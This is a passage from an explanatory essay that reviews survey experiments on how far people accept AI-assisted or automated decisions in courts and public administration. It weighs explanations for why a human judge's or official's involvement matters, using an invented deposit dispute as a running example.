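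For gathering information, the most popular answer was an intermediate level of automation, which 40 percent of respondents chose. For analysing the information, choosing the result and writing it up, a low level was the most popular, and only 17 to 21 percent chose an intermediate level for each. Respondents didn't distinguish reliably between these three stages. Lawyers were more reluctant than other people to automate the last stage.

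This evidence suggests that people would be less troubled by a tool that finds earlier rulings about old floors than by one that drafts the judgment. If so, the American Arbitration Association and the Los Angeles court are using AI where people are more wary of it, though in both a human reviews the draft. We can't tell from the survey how people would react to such a review. Its respondents were volunteers from legal websites, Facebook groups and the researchers' contacts, and they chose a level of automation without a specific case to consider.

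The consequences of the decision matter as well as the stage. In another online survey, 150 people rated their trust in several ways a judge might use AI. They trusted it least for deciding the length of a sentence, and more for setting fines and fees or helping to write a legal decision. A judge remained involved in each of these uses, so respondents' trust did not depend only on whether a human took part.

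### How much say must the judge have?

Hüning, Mechtenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Public Perception on Authority, Transparency, and Bias of AI in Courts*, tested whether people prefer judges who have more freedom to ignore an AI tool. They studied 2,864 people in the United Kingdom in October and November 2021. Participants read about judges who use an AI tool to help decide whether to release prisoners early. The tool rates each prisoner's risk of reoffending as low, middle or high.

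In half the versions, the judge had to take the risk score into account, while in the other half the judge could decide whether to use it and how much weight to give it. Hüning and colleagues also varied whether a federal institution or a private company had developed the tool, and whether the developers had adjusted it to prevent discrimination. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that criminal courts should adopt the tool.

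Support was almost the same whether or not the judge was free to ignore the score. It averaged 3.27 on the five-point scale when the judge could ignore the score and 3.21 when the judge had to use it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the sample was larger, this result is more informative than finding no difference among 264 people. Even allowing for the margin of error, the judge's freedom probably raised support by no more than about 0.14 points.

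Lawyers would find this result strange, since the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence precisely because the judge had not let the score determine it. The public may care less about that distinction, or may assume that a judge who must consider a score can still reject what it implies. The experiment suggests that once a judge is present, people may not look closely at what the judge is free to do. It doesn't show that they would accept a tool that released or detained prisoners by itself, because a judge made the final decision in both versions.

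The choice of developer did affect support, which averaged 3.35 for a tool from a federal institution and 3.14 for one from a private company. Hüning and colleagues treat this as an effect of transparency, because they expect a public developer to allow more oversight. Participants may also have distrusted companies that profit from courts. Either way, the result is relevant to Los Angeles, which bought its drafting tool from a private company. Adjusting the tool to counter discrimination had no detectable effect on support.

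The more biased participants thought judges were, the more they favoured the AI tool. An average can therefore hide opposite reactions to human involvement. A judge's involvement may reassure a tenant who thinks judges are careful but worry one who expects the judge to side with landlords. Chen and colleagues recruited a sample that matched the population by race, but they report the fairness gap only for the whole sample, so we can't tell whether the gap is smaller among groups with more reason to distrust judges.

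Hüning and colleagues then had participants who had read the same version discuss it online for seven minutes in groups of three, after which they could revise their answers. Of the 2,687 who took part in a chat, 525 changed their minds. Average support for the tool among those 525 fell from 3.42 to 2.89. Across everyone who chatted, the drop was about a tenth of a point.

Participants whose two chat partners both favoured the tool hardly changed their answers on average, while those whose partners both opposed it lowered their support by 0.32 points. A tenant who receives an automated ruling will probably discuss it with someone, so first reactions to a vignette may overstate how favourably people will view the arrangement a week later.

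### Where the human judge had no advantage

Watamura and colleagues had a judge and a machine disagree about a murder case. They asked 1,735 people in Japan in one experiment, and 1,731 in another, to act as jurors. The task was less artificial in Japan than it would be elsewhere, because citizens there can decide verdicts and sentences together with professional judges.

In the first experiment, participants read about a woman who had strangled her husband in his sleep. Some read that he had regularly beaten her, a mitigating circumstance, and others that she was fed up with him because he was chronically ill. In half the versions, an experienced judge recommended prison and an AI system recommended a suspended sentence, and in the other half they swapped. Participants chose a point on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). If they gave the judge more weight than the AI system,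 their answers should have been closer to prison when the judge recommended it.

Watamura and colleagues expected people to defer to the judge when there were mitigating circumstances, because such cases call for human understanding. Participants did choose suspended sentences more often in those cases, but it didn't matter whether the judge or the AI had recommended one. The second experiment, about a defendant who killed his mother when she had terminal cancer, had the same result.

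This result seriously challenges the idea that people automatically prefer a human opinion. But participants may not have trusted the human and the machine equally, since the averages would be the same if they had ignored both recommendations and judged from the facts. Participants also made the final decision themselves, and people may be happy to hear a machine's advice on a sentence without wanting it to decide the sentence.

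Other findings are also mixed. Watamura and colleagues cite an experiment in which 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters, such as starting a lawsuit. They also cite Hayashi and colleagues, whose mock jurors considered sentencing requests from both an AI and human experts in a robbery and murder case, but gave the human experts more weight when they wanted a heavier sentence in more crucial decisions.

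Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2024), in *Perceptions of Justice*, found an apparent advantage for AI over a human judge, at least for a petty offence. Their 209 participants read about a person who refused to pick up a dog's waste and received two hours of community service, or about one who set fire to dry grass and received a year in prison. Either a judge or an AI program had analysed the offence. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the punishment would discourage people from committing the offence.

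The average for dog waste was 5.07 when an AI program imposed the punishment and 3.84 when a judge did. This 1.23-point difference is much larger than the fairness gap in the bail case, although the two scales measure different things. The average for the fire was slightly higher with the judge (4.37) than with the AI program (3.94), but the difference could be due to chance.

People can believe that a punishment deters others without accepting it themselves. They might expect dog owners to fear a program because owners can't persuade it to change its mind. Fairness ratings are more relevant here, and participants thought the punishment for dog waste was about equally fair whether the judge (5.57 on average) or the AI (5.61) imposed it. A human may add little in a minor case with an obvious answer, and the same could be true of an undisputed claim for a deposit.

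The experiment can't support a much stronger conclusion. Students on a course recruited the participants from their friends, families and fellow students, so fewer than 50 people rated each version of the dog case. The participants also judged the fairness of the sanction, whereas Chen and colleagues asked about the fairness of the procedure. Someone could think two hours of cleaning is a fair penalty and still dislike how the court arrived at it. Grolleau and colleagues call their findings tentative and say they can only speculate about why the two offences produced different results.

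### From a rating to a paid deposit

None of these experiments followed people who had lost a real case. Most participants judged what happened to a stranger or imagined a dispute of their own, so they had nothing at stake. Someone who has actually lost money, like the tenant who is out 2,000 euros, might care more about having a human judge, or might care mainly about getting the money back quickly.

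Fairness ratings also measure only part of acceptance. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who thought the law was fair were more likely to obey it, and infer that robot judges might reduce compliance. That is plausible, but they didn't measure compliance, so we don't know whether a landlord who rates a procedure 4.2 instead of 4.8 would be slower to obey an order to return a deposit.

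Even a small rise in appeals could add a lot of work for a court. In the invented court, judges spend 436 hours a year on appeals. If distrust of the software led the parties to appeal another 5 percent of the 10,000 rulings, the judges would need 500 more hours, more than doubling the time they spend on appeals. If people complained in surveys but appealed no more often, the fairness gap would not add to the judges' hours.

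The participants also seldom resembled the people courts deal with. Hüning and colleagues' participants were two-thirds female, 34 years old on average, and more educated than the general population. More than half of the Lithuanian respondents had some experience of court, but only 24 had been litigants. Chen and colleagues used samples that matched the American population better, but they warn that people in other countries may expect different things from a judge.

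Several of the main experiments took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Few of Chen and colleagues' participants had probably had a long conversation with a machine when they imagined a hearing before an algorithm in 2020 and 2021. Someone who now asks a chatbot about a lease may find such a hearing less strange, but may also trust it less after seeing the chatbot invent a clause. The later studies don't settle which influence is stronger. The Japanese jurors, whom Watamura and colleagues began recruiting in December 2023, showed no preference for the judge, while Demir and colleagues' participants still rated the AI judge as less fair.

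A court where judges already sign off on automated decisions could collect better evidence without changing any rulings. It could send half the parties a letter saying only that a judge approved the decision, and the other half a letter truthfully adding that software wrote the draft and the judge spent six minutes on it. It could then compare how many in each group pay on time and how many appeal.

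## How much human involvement does acceptance require?

If a court told a tenant that a judge had spent only six minutes on their claim, the tenant's reaction would help show whether acceptance depends on how much the human does or only on whether a human is involved. Researchers have come closer to testing this outside the courts, in studies of decisions by police officers, school boards, immigration authorities and permit offices.

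Some of their findings should carry over to courts. Like judges, these officials apply general rules to particular people with the power of the state behind them, and they can share the work with a machine in similar ways. But a deposit ruling always has two opposing parties, unlike a school's decision to reject an applicant. Many of the officials' tasks are predictions, such as whether a pupil will graduate, while the court must establish past facts, such as whether a tenant damaged a floor. People may also expect more personal attention from a judge than from a parking office, so nominal human involvement that is enough for a permit might not be enough for a ruling. As in the court experiments, participants responded to a description of the human's role, not to the work itself.

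### Four versions of the same decision

*Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) reports the most thorough of these experiments. The 1,598 participants, recruited in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each read about three public decisions. In the first, a police officer assesses the risk of violent assaults and decides whether to have everyone in a small area of the city searched for weapons. In the second, a school admissions board accepts or rejects an applicant based on the applicant's chance of graduating. In the third, a case manager chooses where to place a refugee based on the refugee's chance of finding work there.

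The study used four versions of each decision. In the fully human version, the official analyses the material and decides. With high involvement, an algorithm analyses the material, but the official always does a full analysis as well before deciding. With low involvement, the official usually relies on the algorithm alone and only sometimes does a separate analysis. Under full automation, the algorithm decides and the official cannot override it.

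Each participant saw the same version in all three settings and rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, without learning how any case turned out. The averages were as follows.

| Setting | Human alone | High involvement | Low involvement | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive policing | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
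| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

High involvement had the highest average in every setting, and full automation had the lowest. Participants even preferred high involvement to a human working alone, although in school admissions that difference could be due to chance. They preferred it partly because they expected it to be more accurate. All the averages were above the midpoint of the scale, so even full automation was not something most people found outrageous.

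### Is a little involvement better than none?

Across the three settings, low involvement scored 0.20 points higher than full automation. The difference is probably real but very small. If we picked one rating at random from each group, the low-involvement rating would be higher about 53 percent of the time, counting ties as half. On the simplest test, chance would produce a gap this large about 3 percent of the time. That test overstates the certainty because it treats each person's three ratings as if they came from three people, but a regression that accounts for the repeated ratings and for participants' age, education and politics also supports the difference.

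The evidence is weaker within each individual setting. In policing and refugee placement the gap could be due to chance, and in school admissions it was even smaller, at 0.16 points. Each setting has only a third of the ratings, so the analysis could easily miss a small benefit. A court could not rely on gaining such a benefit by having a judge occasionally look at a file.

Whether low involvement is enough also depends on the comparison. Full automation scored 0.25 points lower than a human working alone. Low involvement made up most of that difference, and what remained was too small for the researchers to detect. Moving from low to high involvement added another 0.36 points, more than moving from none to low, and this increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. Participants evidently cared about how much the official did as well as whether one was involved.

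Low involvement seems about as fair as a human alone, but school admissions were an exception. There it recovered only about a third of the loss, and participants rated it clearly below a decision by the board itself. The school board is more like a court than the officer who orders searches of a neighbourhood, because it interviews an applicant and then decides about that one person. But the refugee's case manager also holds an interview, and there low involvement scored only 0.06 points below a human alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that people may have liked the school board because it is a group, but they didn't design the experiment to test this. We can't tell whether the result for a single judge deciding a deposit claim would be closer to the school board's or the case manager's.

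In an experiment by Ric Simmons, 600 people found a judge's bail decisions about as fair with a computer program's assistance as without it. But Chen and colleagues took his work to show that people are sceptical of judges who use algorithms, so it offers only limited support for either view.

The public's standard for human involvement differs from the law's. The EU's data protection regulators might well treat most decisions in the low-involvement version as solely automated, but participants found that version about as fair, on average, as one in which a person does everything.

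### What the four versions leave out

None of the four versions matches sign-off exactly. The official with low involvement ignores most cases and studies a few in depth, whereas a judge under sign-off glances at all of them. Low involvement is closer to escalation, but the description gives no criteria for choosing which cases to analyze fully. It also doesn't define "sometimes", so one participant may have imagined that the official studies one case in twenty, and another nearly half.

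Under low involvement, unlike full automation, the official does some work and can reject the algorithm's assessment. Participants may have valued the power to reject more than the work, but none of them rated an arrangement in which a judge could reject every draft without reading any.

The most popular version, high involvement, also takes the most time. The official repeats the algorithm's entire analysis, so the algorithm saves no time, as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach acknowledge. In the invented court, judges would spend an hour on each of the 10,000 claims, or 10,000 hours in total. If they instead studied one claim in five and followed the software in the rest, they would need 2,000 hours. Spending the extra 8,000 hours would raise ratings by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale if deposit claims followed the same pattern, though judges would also correct many more errors.

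The sample had a higher share of men (63 percent) and university graduates (more than three-quarters) than the American population. The researchers asked how much participants would want each procedure in a case that concerned them personally and in cases involving the general public, and the answers followed much the same pattern. This gives mild support for applying the results to real litigants, although participants only imagined having a personal stake.

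### A small share of a choice between systems

*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a December 2019 survey of 2,143 people in the United Kingdom about systems for processing work visas and residents' parking permits. Respondents chose between pairs of systems whose features varied at random, including price, accuracy and the right to appeal. This method, called a conjoint experiment, gives respondents a comparison that people who see only one procedure lack, and it measures how much each feature matters to them when they have to give up one thing to get another.

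The experiment also varied the algorithm's share of the decision, which was 100, 75, 50 or 25 percent. An administrator processed the application in every system, but had only a nominal role when the algorithm's share was 100 percent. The experiment therefore comes close to directly comparing nominal with substantial human involvement.

The table gives the percentage-point change in the probability that respondents would choose a system. Officials had little discretion over who gets a permit in one version of the parking task and a lot in the other.

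| Change to the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share rises from none to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| No appeal is possible | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |

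Only the result for visas is firm evidence that people want the human to do more. The 3-point rise for parking permits with little discretion meets only a lenient statistical standard. Where officials had much discretion, respondents seemed to prefer a human share of 25 percent, which raised the probability by 4 points, but this too meets only the lenient standard. Respondents also rated each system's fairness, and the human's share affected those ratings even less than it affected their choices.

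Accuracy mattered far more than the human share of the decision. For visas, raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent increased support twice as much as giving the administrator three-quarters of the decision. Horvath and colleagues had also expected a larger human share to make people more forgiving of a system's faults, such as poor accuracy or the lack of an appeal, but they found little sign of this. The clearest exception was for parking permits with little discretion, where a larger human share made people somewhat more willing to accept a high price.

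The results on appeals are encouraging for courts that let software decide first. Losing the right to appeal reduced support more than twice as much as a larger human share increased it. However, respondents were not told who would hear the appeal. They may have assumed it would be a person, in which case they partly wanted human involvement at a later stage.

The human's share may matter more than the averages suggest, for two reasons. First, it is hard to picture an administrator making 25 percent of a visa decision. "The official always does a full analysis" is easier to understand, which may help explain why Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants reacted more strongly. Second, the averages hide a difference between people. Respondents who preferred to deal with officials in person or by phone chose visa systems with no human share 47 percent of the time and systems with a 75 percent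 human share 54 percent of the time. Among people who preferred to use an app, the human's share made no clear difference. A tenant who files a claim through an app may therefore care less about the judge's role than one who files in person.

### One sentence about an overseer

Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, tested the effect of a human's presence without describing what that human does. They had 294 people rate government decisions made by a computer program, and 305 others rate similar decisions made by people. Each respondent read thirty short descriptions and used a slider from −100 to 100 to rate how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate. The decisions ranged from which potholes to repair to which prisoners to release on parole. Between 10 and 50 percent of the decisions turned out to be wrong.

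Some descriptions of the computer program ended with the statement that the organisation hires a professional to oversee the decision. Others ended with the statement that the organisation notifies citizens that a program makes the decision, or that it does neither.

| Arrangement | Average legitimacy rating |
|---|---|
| Program with a professional overseeing it | 8.94 |
| Program with notice to citizens | −3.86 |
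| Program with neither | −26.39 |
| Human decision | −8.72 |

With the other features held constant, the sentence about a professional raised the rating by about 11 points compared with notice. An error rate 10 percentage points higher lowered it by almost the same amount. The invented court's software gets only 8 percent of claims wrong, so on this scale one sentence about an overseer would add more legitimacy than eliminating every error. This extrapolates below the lowest error rate in the experiment, but it shows that an institution might gain acceptance with little effort and without improving any of its decisions.

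Human oversight mattered most when the stakes were high. Stating that a person was in charge added 19 points for parole, 17 for policing and 13 for health services, but only 2 for potholes, a difference that could be due to chance. Waldman and Martin had expected oversight to help least with important decisions. Parole is the closest of their examples to a court's work, so a court might benefit more than most offices from announcing that a person is in charge.

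The larger contrast, between a program with an overseer and one with neither safeguard, partly reflects how the researchers described the program with neither. Respondents read that the organisation "does not notify citizens or provide oversight", which may have sounded like an admission of negligence. The table also doesn't show that people prefer a supervised program to a human decision-maker, because different respondents rated the human decisions, and the descriptions of those decisions mentioned no overseer.

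Respondents learned almost nothing about the professional. They did not know how many cases this person read or whether he or she could change anything. The article gives two versions of the sentence, one of which calls the overseer a "privacy professional", whose duties might have little to do with whether the right prisoner is released. People may have imagined someone competent and careful. If so, the sentence increased acceptance because they believed the human played a substantial part, and a court that accurately described a cursory review would gain less acceptance.

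Naomi Aoki's *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"* (2021) concerns a similar message. The University of Tokyo's *Faculty news* lists it as a study of public trust in AI, based on an online experiment. As its title indicates, Aoki studied an assurance of human involvement, which an institution can give regardless of how much its staff do. Trust in AI also differs somewhat from willingness to be bound by its decisions.

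Most of these results would make sense if people respond strongly to a human's presence and less strongly to that person's share of the work. Waldman and Martin varied whether there was an overseer and found a large effect. Horvath and colleagues kept an administrator in every system, varied only how much of the work that person did, and found small effects. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results don't fit this pattern, because moving from low to high involvement raised fairness ratings more than moving from none to low. Their high-involvement version spelled out what the official did in each case, so a court that wants people to recognize a thorough review may have to explain the judge's work as well as name the judge.

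### Advice, control and the preferred share

*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen, 2024) reports three studies of people in the United Kingdom. When asked directly how much weight AI should have, respondents wanted humans to dominate, with AI having considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts. They preferred AI to give these people advice and information rather than decide by itself, and were more willing to accept it where the subject was not ideologically charged.

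This seems to contradict the weak effect of the human's share in the permit experiment, but the questions differ. Someone can want a human to have most of the weight and still choose the system that is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. A tenant might call a judge's decision essential in a survey and then accept a machine's ruling that arrives the same afternoon. A court designing a procedure can learn more from choices that involve trade-offs than from stated ideals, though real choices would be more informative still.

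The amount of human work can also vary widely when AI only gives advice. The software in the invented court is formally giving advice whenever it drafts a ruling for a judge to sign. Respondents who say they want AI to advise probably expect a person to weigh the advice against other information, so a court could use AI as an adviser and still not give them what they want.

In a 2021 study that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach summarise, Nagtegaal asked public employees about decisions that affected them. The employees found human decisions fairer than fully algorithmic ones for complex tasks that are hard to express in numbers, but found algorithmic decisions fairer for simpler tasks. Joint decisions by a human and an algorithm scored between the two, but their scores did not differ reliably from those of human decisions.

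Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm's forecasts if they could modify them, even slightly. The study is often cited as evidence that a little human control can greatly increase acceptance. It might help explain why a judge would accept a drafting tool with an "edit" button, but it is much weaker evidence about the tenant, because the people in those experiments used the algorithm and were not judged by it. Slight control may satisfy the person who has it without reassuring someone who only hears about it. The closest equivalent for the tenant would be a chance to correct the machine's summary before the ruling, as parties can in the American Arbitration Association's procedure.

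### When people distrust the human

More human involvement does not help if people distrust the human. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's policing example, a police officer working alone scored 4.51 and full automation scored 4.50. The researchers suggest that this reflects a loss of trust in the police after repeated abuses, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020. An algorithm combined with high involvement by an officer scored higher, at 5.02. Participants may have hoped that each would restrain the other.

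Miller and Keiser found a similar pattern in a 2021 experiment on traffic enforcement. Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that the local force employed too few Black officers. In Marcinkowski and colleagues' survey, students rated university admissions by an algorithm as fairer and less biased than admissions by a human committee, the reverse of what Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found for schools. The students may have been thinking of their own experience with such committees.

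Discretion can cause the same unease. Horvath and colleagues' respondents did not clearly want humans to have a large share in the decision when officials could decide who needed a parking permit most. The experiment doesn't show why, but people may worry that an official will favour some applicants over others. A court has better protections against favouritism than a parking office, including public reasons and appeals. Even so, a tenant who thinks local judges favour landlords might prefer a judge who only checks the software's arithmetic to one who decides how much wear is ordinary.

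### Learning that the review was brief

There appears to be no published experiment, through 2026, in which people judge a decision after learning that its human reviewer barely looked at it. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's low-involvement version comes closest, because participants read that the official usually relies on the algorithm alone. But they read this at the outset, as a description of how the office works, so they had no earlier belief that the official was careful.

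Suppose instead that the tenant receives a ruling with a judge's name on it, assumes that the judge studied the file, and later reads in a newspaper that judges approve such drafts in thirty seconds. Judging by the difference between high and low involvement, the procedure would then seem roughly 0.36 points less fair. That estimate may be too low, because an official who studies some cases in depth does more than a judge who studies none. It also leaves out any resentment at having been misled, which the experiments can't measure because nobody misled the participants about the official's role.

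A court that told people from the start how brief the review is would avoid this resentment. Its procedure might still seem slightly fairer than full automation, but it would seem less fair than it does when people imagine a more careful judge.

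## Why would a human presence make a decision easier to accept?

A tenant who learns that a judge spent thirty seconds on the deposit claim could be annoyed because nobody looked for mistakes, nobody listened, or nobody can now explain the ruling. A judge who hears both sides, reads the file, decides and signs would address all three complaints, so researchers can't tell which complaints matter by only comparing such a judge with a machine. They would need to study people who do part of a judge's work, such as listening without deciding.

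The literature suggests at least six explanations. Each calls for a different kind of human in the deposit dispute and predicts a different test result.

| What people may want | Who would be enough in the deposit dispute | What a test should find |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors | A judge who opens the file and finds the missing photograph | The human matters less once people know that the machine is accurate |
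| A hearing | An officer who listens to both sides, even if software decides | A listener with no power to decide does about as well as a judge |
| Someone answerable | A named judge who has to account for the ruling | A name helps even when the review stays the same |
| A judge who could be in their place | A person who really decides, and who could one day be a party to such a dispute | A human without power does no better than full automation, once people know |
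| A safe compromise | Any human who puts the procedure between two extremes | The advantage shrinks when people see only one procedure |
| What they are used to | A judge who looks and behaves as judges always have | The advantage fades with experience of machine rulings |

### Catching errors

People may expect a human to notice what the machine gets wrong. *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024) reports people's reasons for trusting one system over another, and one group of reasons rested on the belief that a system can't perform as well as a human. The best evidence from a court case comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the fairness gap than beliefs about being heard or understood.

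If concern about errors were the whole explanation, a human should matter most where the algorithm is least accurate. In Horvath and colleagues' permit experiment, however, a larger human share did little to make people more tolerant of an inaccurate algorithm. Waldman and Martin's results also fit this explanation poorly, because an overseer raised the ratings even when the error rate was held constant. Respondents who cared only about errors had no obvious reason to value such an overseer, unless they assumed that the overseer would correct the mistakes afterwards.

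Chen and colleagues told participants that both decision-makers were highly accurate. This didn't close the gap in the bail case, but participants evidently weren't convinced. A fairer test, which none of these three experiments included, would show people a long and credible record of correct rulings and then measure the gap again.

In a survey reported in *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for AI to reason more as people do, 86.6 percent of respondents could imagine situations in which they would prefer, among equally accurate AI systems, one that reasoned like a thoughtful person and explained itself truthfully. It is easy to imagine one such situation, and the survey doesn't measure the value of a human because it compared only kinds of AI. Still, the result suggests that many people care about how decisions are made as well as how often they are right.

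The kind of error may also matter. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) describe a common defence of human judgment, that people can spot errors of interpretation, some disastrous, that machines miss. They think this defence will weaken as the technology improves. Until then, a tenant may worry more about software that charges for a floor in somebody else's flat than about software that gets the amount wrong by 50 euros. An average error rate would not settle that worry, so the court would have to publish how often its software makes absurd mistakes and how bad they are.

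On this explanation, the tenant needs a judge who reviews the file, and the judge's name and manner are irrelevant. The judge could even work out of sight, as long as the tenant learned the results of the checks. If the software's errors fell from 800 to 50 in 10,000 claims, the tenant should barely mind having no judge.

### Being heard

Psychologists use "voice" to mean the chance to present one's side of a case to the person deciding it. As Chen and colleagues recount, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued in the 1970s that people value voice because it gives the adjudicator information and gives the speaker some influence over the result. Allan Lind, Tom Tyler and others later found that people value voice even when it has little influence, because being invited to speak means being treated as a member of the community whose views count.

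An experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, published in 1990, tested whether people value having a say only because it can influence the decision. Some participants could comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, some could comment only afterwards, and some had no say. Those who commented too late to change the target still thought the procedure was fairer than those with no say did, though less fair than those who commented beforehand did.

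This is the main reason to think that a court officer who listens but doesn't decide could satisfy the tenant. The officer might telephone both parties, write down what they say about the floor and add it to the file before the software rules. But Chen and colleagues note that people have to feel that someone took their participation seriously. They cite work by Derek Avery and Miguel Quiñones in which speaking up made a procedure seem less fair when people saw little chance of affecting the result. A tenant who spends fifteen minutes pleading with an officer and then receives a ruling that reflects nothing they said may be angrier than one who only filled in a form.

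Voice explains why people want a hearing better than it explains why they want a human there. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study also valued a hearing before a computer. Research that Chen and colleagues review shows that people apply social manners to computers even though they know they are dealing with machines. For example, they rate a computer more gently when the computer itself prompts them for the rating than when a person asks. People who treat a computer this way may also feel that it has listened to them.

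Nobody in those experiments spoke to a person while a machine decided, so the experiments don't test the prediction about a listener who has no say in the decision. A court could test it by having some tenants speak to an officer, others to the software and others to a judge. The software would decide for the first two groups and the judge for the third. If people just want a human to listen, the officer's group should be nearly as satisfied as the judge's.

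People may also care less about having a voice in a decision than about being able to change it. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the research, describes a 2019 experiment in which letting people adjust, and so overrule, an algorithm's division of resources made them think the algorithm fairer. In the deposit case, the equivalent would be to let the tenant and the landlord amend a proposed split together before it binds them, which requires no court official.

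### Someone to answer for the ruling

The German justice ministry insists that a human must make the final decision in a legal dispute and personally account for it, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*. The ministry derives this from the constitution, which reserves judicial power for judges. Apart from the constitutional requirement, people may also want a particular person who has to explain the ruling and face criticism if it is bad.

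The most relevant experiments also concern bail. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two, with 200 people each, that distinguished eight meanings of "responsibility". Participants blamed an AI system about as much as a human for the same task, and held both causally responsible to a similar degree. But they assigned humans more responsibility for the present and the future, which roughly means the duties that come with a task rather than blame for how it went.

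They also expected a justification from humans and AI systems alike, so wanting reasons does not by itself mean wanting a human. The difference seems to be that a person can take on obligations, such as looking into a complaint about the photograph or handling the next case differently.

Some legal scholarship goes further and suggests that people may accept a higher error rate in return for having a specific human to blame. This combines the claim that people will put up with more errors if a human is involved with the claim that they do so because they want someone to blame.

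Some evidence suggests that people trade accuracy for human involvement. In Waldman and Martin's survey, announcing an overseer instead of only notifying citizens made up for roughly 10 percentage points of errors. Horvath and colleagues' results for visas imply a smaller trade. If support rises evenly with accuracy, giving an official three-quarters of the decision was worth about 5 points of accuracy. In the invented court, 5 points would be 500 wrong rulings a year.

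It is reasonable to believe that people will trade some accuracy for human involvement. The evidence that they do so to have someone to blame is much weaker, and that explanation is still a guess. Neither survey mentioned blame, and respondents may have valued the human as a safeguard or for any of the other reasons in the table. Lima and colleagues' results count somewhat against the explanation, since people who readily blame a machine don't need a human for that purpose.

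The court could test whether a judge's name is enough to make a decision easier to accept by sending identical rulings after identical six-minute reviews, half with a judge's name and half with only the court's seal. If it matters to people that someone is answerable for the decision, the name should help. Waldman and Martin's survey can't show whether a name is enough, because its overseer was anonymous and was described as having a job to do.

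The tenant would also need more than a signature. In many countries people can't sue a judge over a mistaken ruling, so the signature doesn't make anyone liable for the error. It becomes worth something if the judge has to reply when the tenant writes to ask why the landlord keeps 600 euros. A court that prints a judge's name but discards such letters only appears answerable.

### A judge who could be in their place

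Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their own defence of human judgment on equality. They argue that in a democracy, the people who judge should also be open to judgment, a condition they call "role-reversibility". Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who votes to convict could one day be the defendant, which gives the decision a sense of "there but for the grace of God". They joke that the legal system will be ready for robot judges "when it incorporates robo-defendants". Software can't go to prison or lose a deposit, so it can't trade places with the person it judges.

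The argument doesn't depend on how often judges are right, so more accurate software wouldn't refute it. In a follow-up paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that no machine could provide it even in principle.

This is a theory of what a democracy owes people, so it could be right even if the public were indifferent to it. Using it to explain acceptance requires separate evidence. Some people do express a similar view. A respondent quoted in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* wrote that "Justice should be at the hands of people, not AI". The study classifies this remark under the belief that machines perform worse, but the respondent doesn't mention performance in it.

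Wanting a human judge is also different from wanting a hearing. *AI in the Courtroom*, a legal analysis of whether there is a right to a human judge, lists two separate risks of dehumanisation: not being heard, and not being subject to human judgment or empathy. For example, a tenant could talk to a sympathetic officer for an hour and still not have a human judge decide the case.

If people want a judge who could be in their place, a human who only listens or only signs the decision should disappoint them, because neither decides anything. The experiments so far give this little support. Hüning and colleagues found that people hardly cared whether a judge was free to disregard a risk score. Chen and colleagues found no reliable sign that the gap was wider for a prison sentence than for a camera refund, although mercy matters far more in sentencing. The divorce experiment by Yalcin and colleagues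 fits better, since participants trusted the algorithm less when the partner was ill. None of these studies described a human with no power at all, which would test the explanation properly.

Who the human is may matter as well. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, summarises a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng that found a general aversion to AI judges but more approval of them among racial and ethnic minorities. One possible explanation is that people who see judges as socially distant from them doubt that they and a judge could ever trade places. Another is that they expect a machine to be less prejudiced. The review's summary doesn't show which explanation is correct.

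There is also a philosophical objection that role-reversal may be valuable only for what it achieves, such as keeping judges from being careless or cruel to people whose troubles they will never share. If so, a machine that treated people considerately for some other reason might not need it. In mock trials described by Watamura and colleagues, an empathetic robot judge earned as much trust as a human, which suggests that some of the public might agree. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would presumably answer that a machine that can never be judged in return is still not an equal, however considerately it treats people.

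In the deposit dispute, this explanation calls for a judge with real authority to decide the hard question of how scratched an old floor may be. It also faces two difficulties that don't arise in a criminal trial. First, mercy to the tenant takes money from the landlord, whereas the state can choose to be merciful to a thief. Second, the judge may find one side's position much easier to imagine. A judge who rents out two flats and last paid rent thirty years ago could easily be in the landlord's position. A court that accepted this explanation might seat a tenant and a landlord beside the judge, much as a jury brings ordinary people into a criminal trial.

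### The middle of the menu

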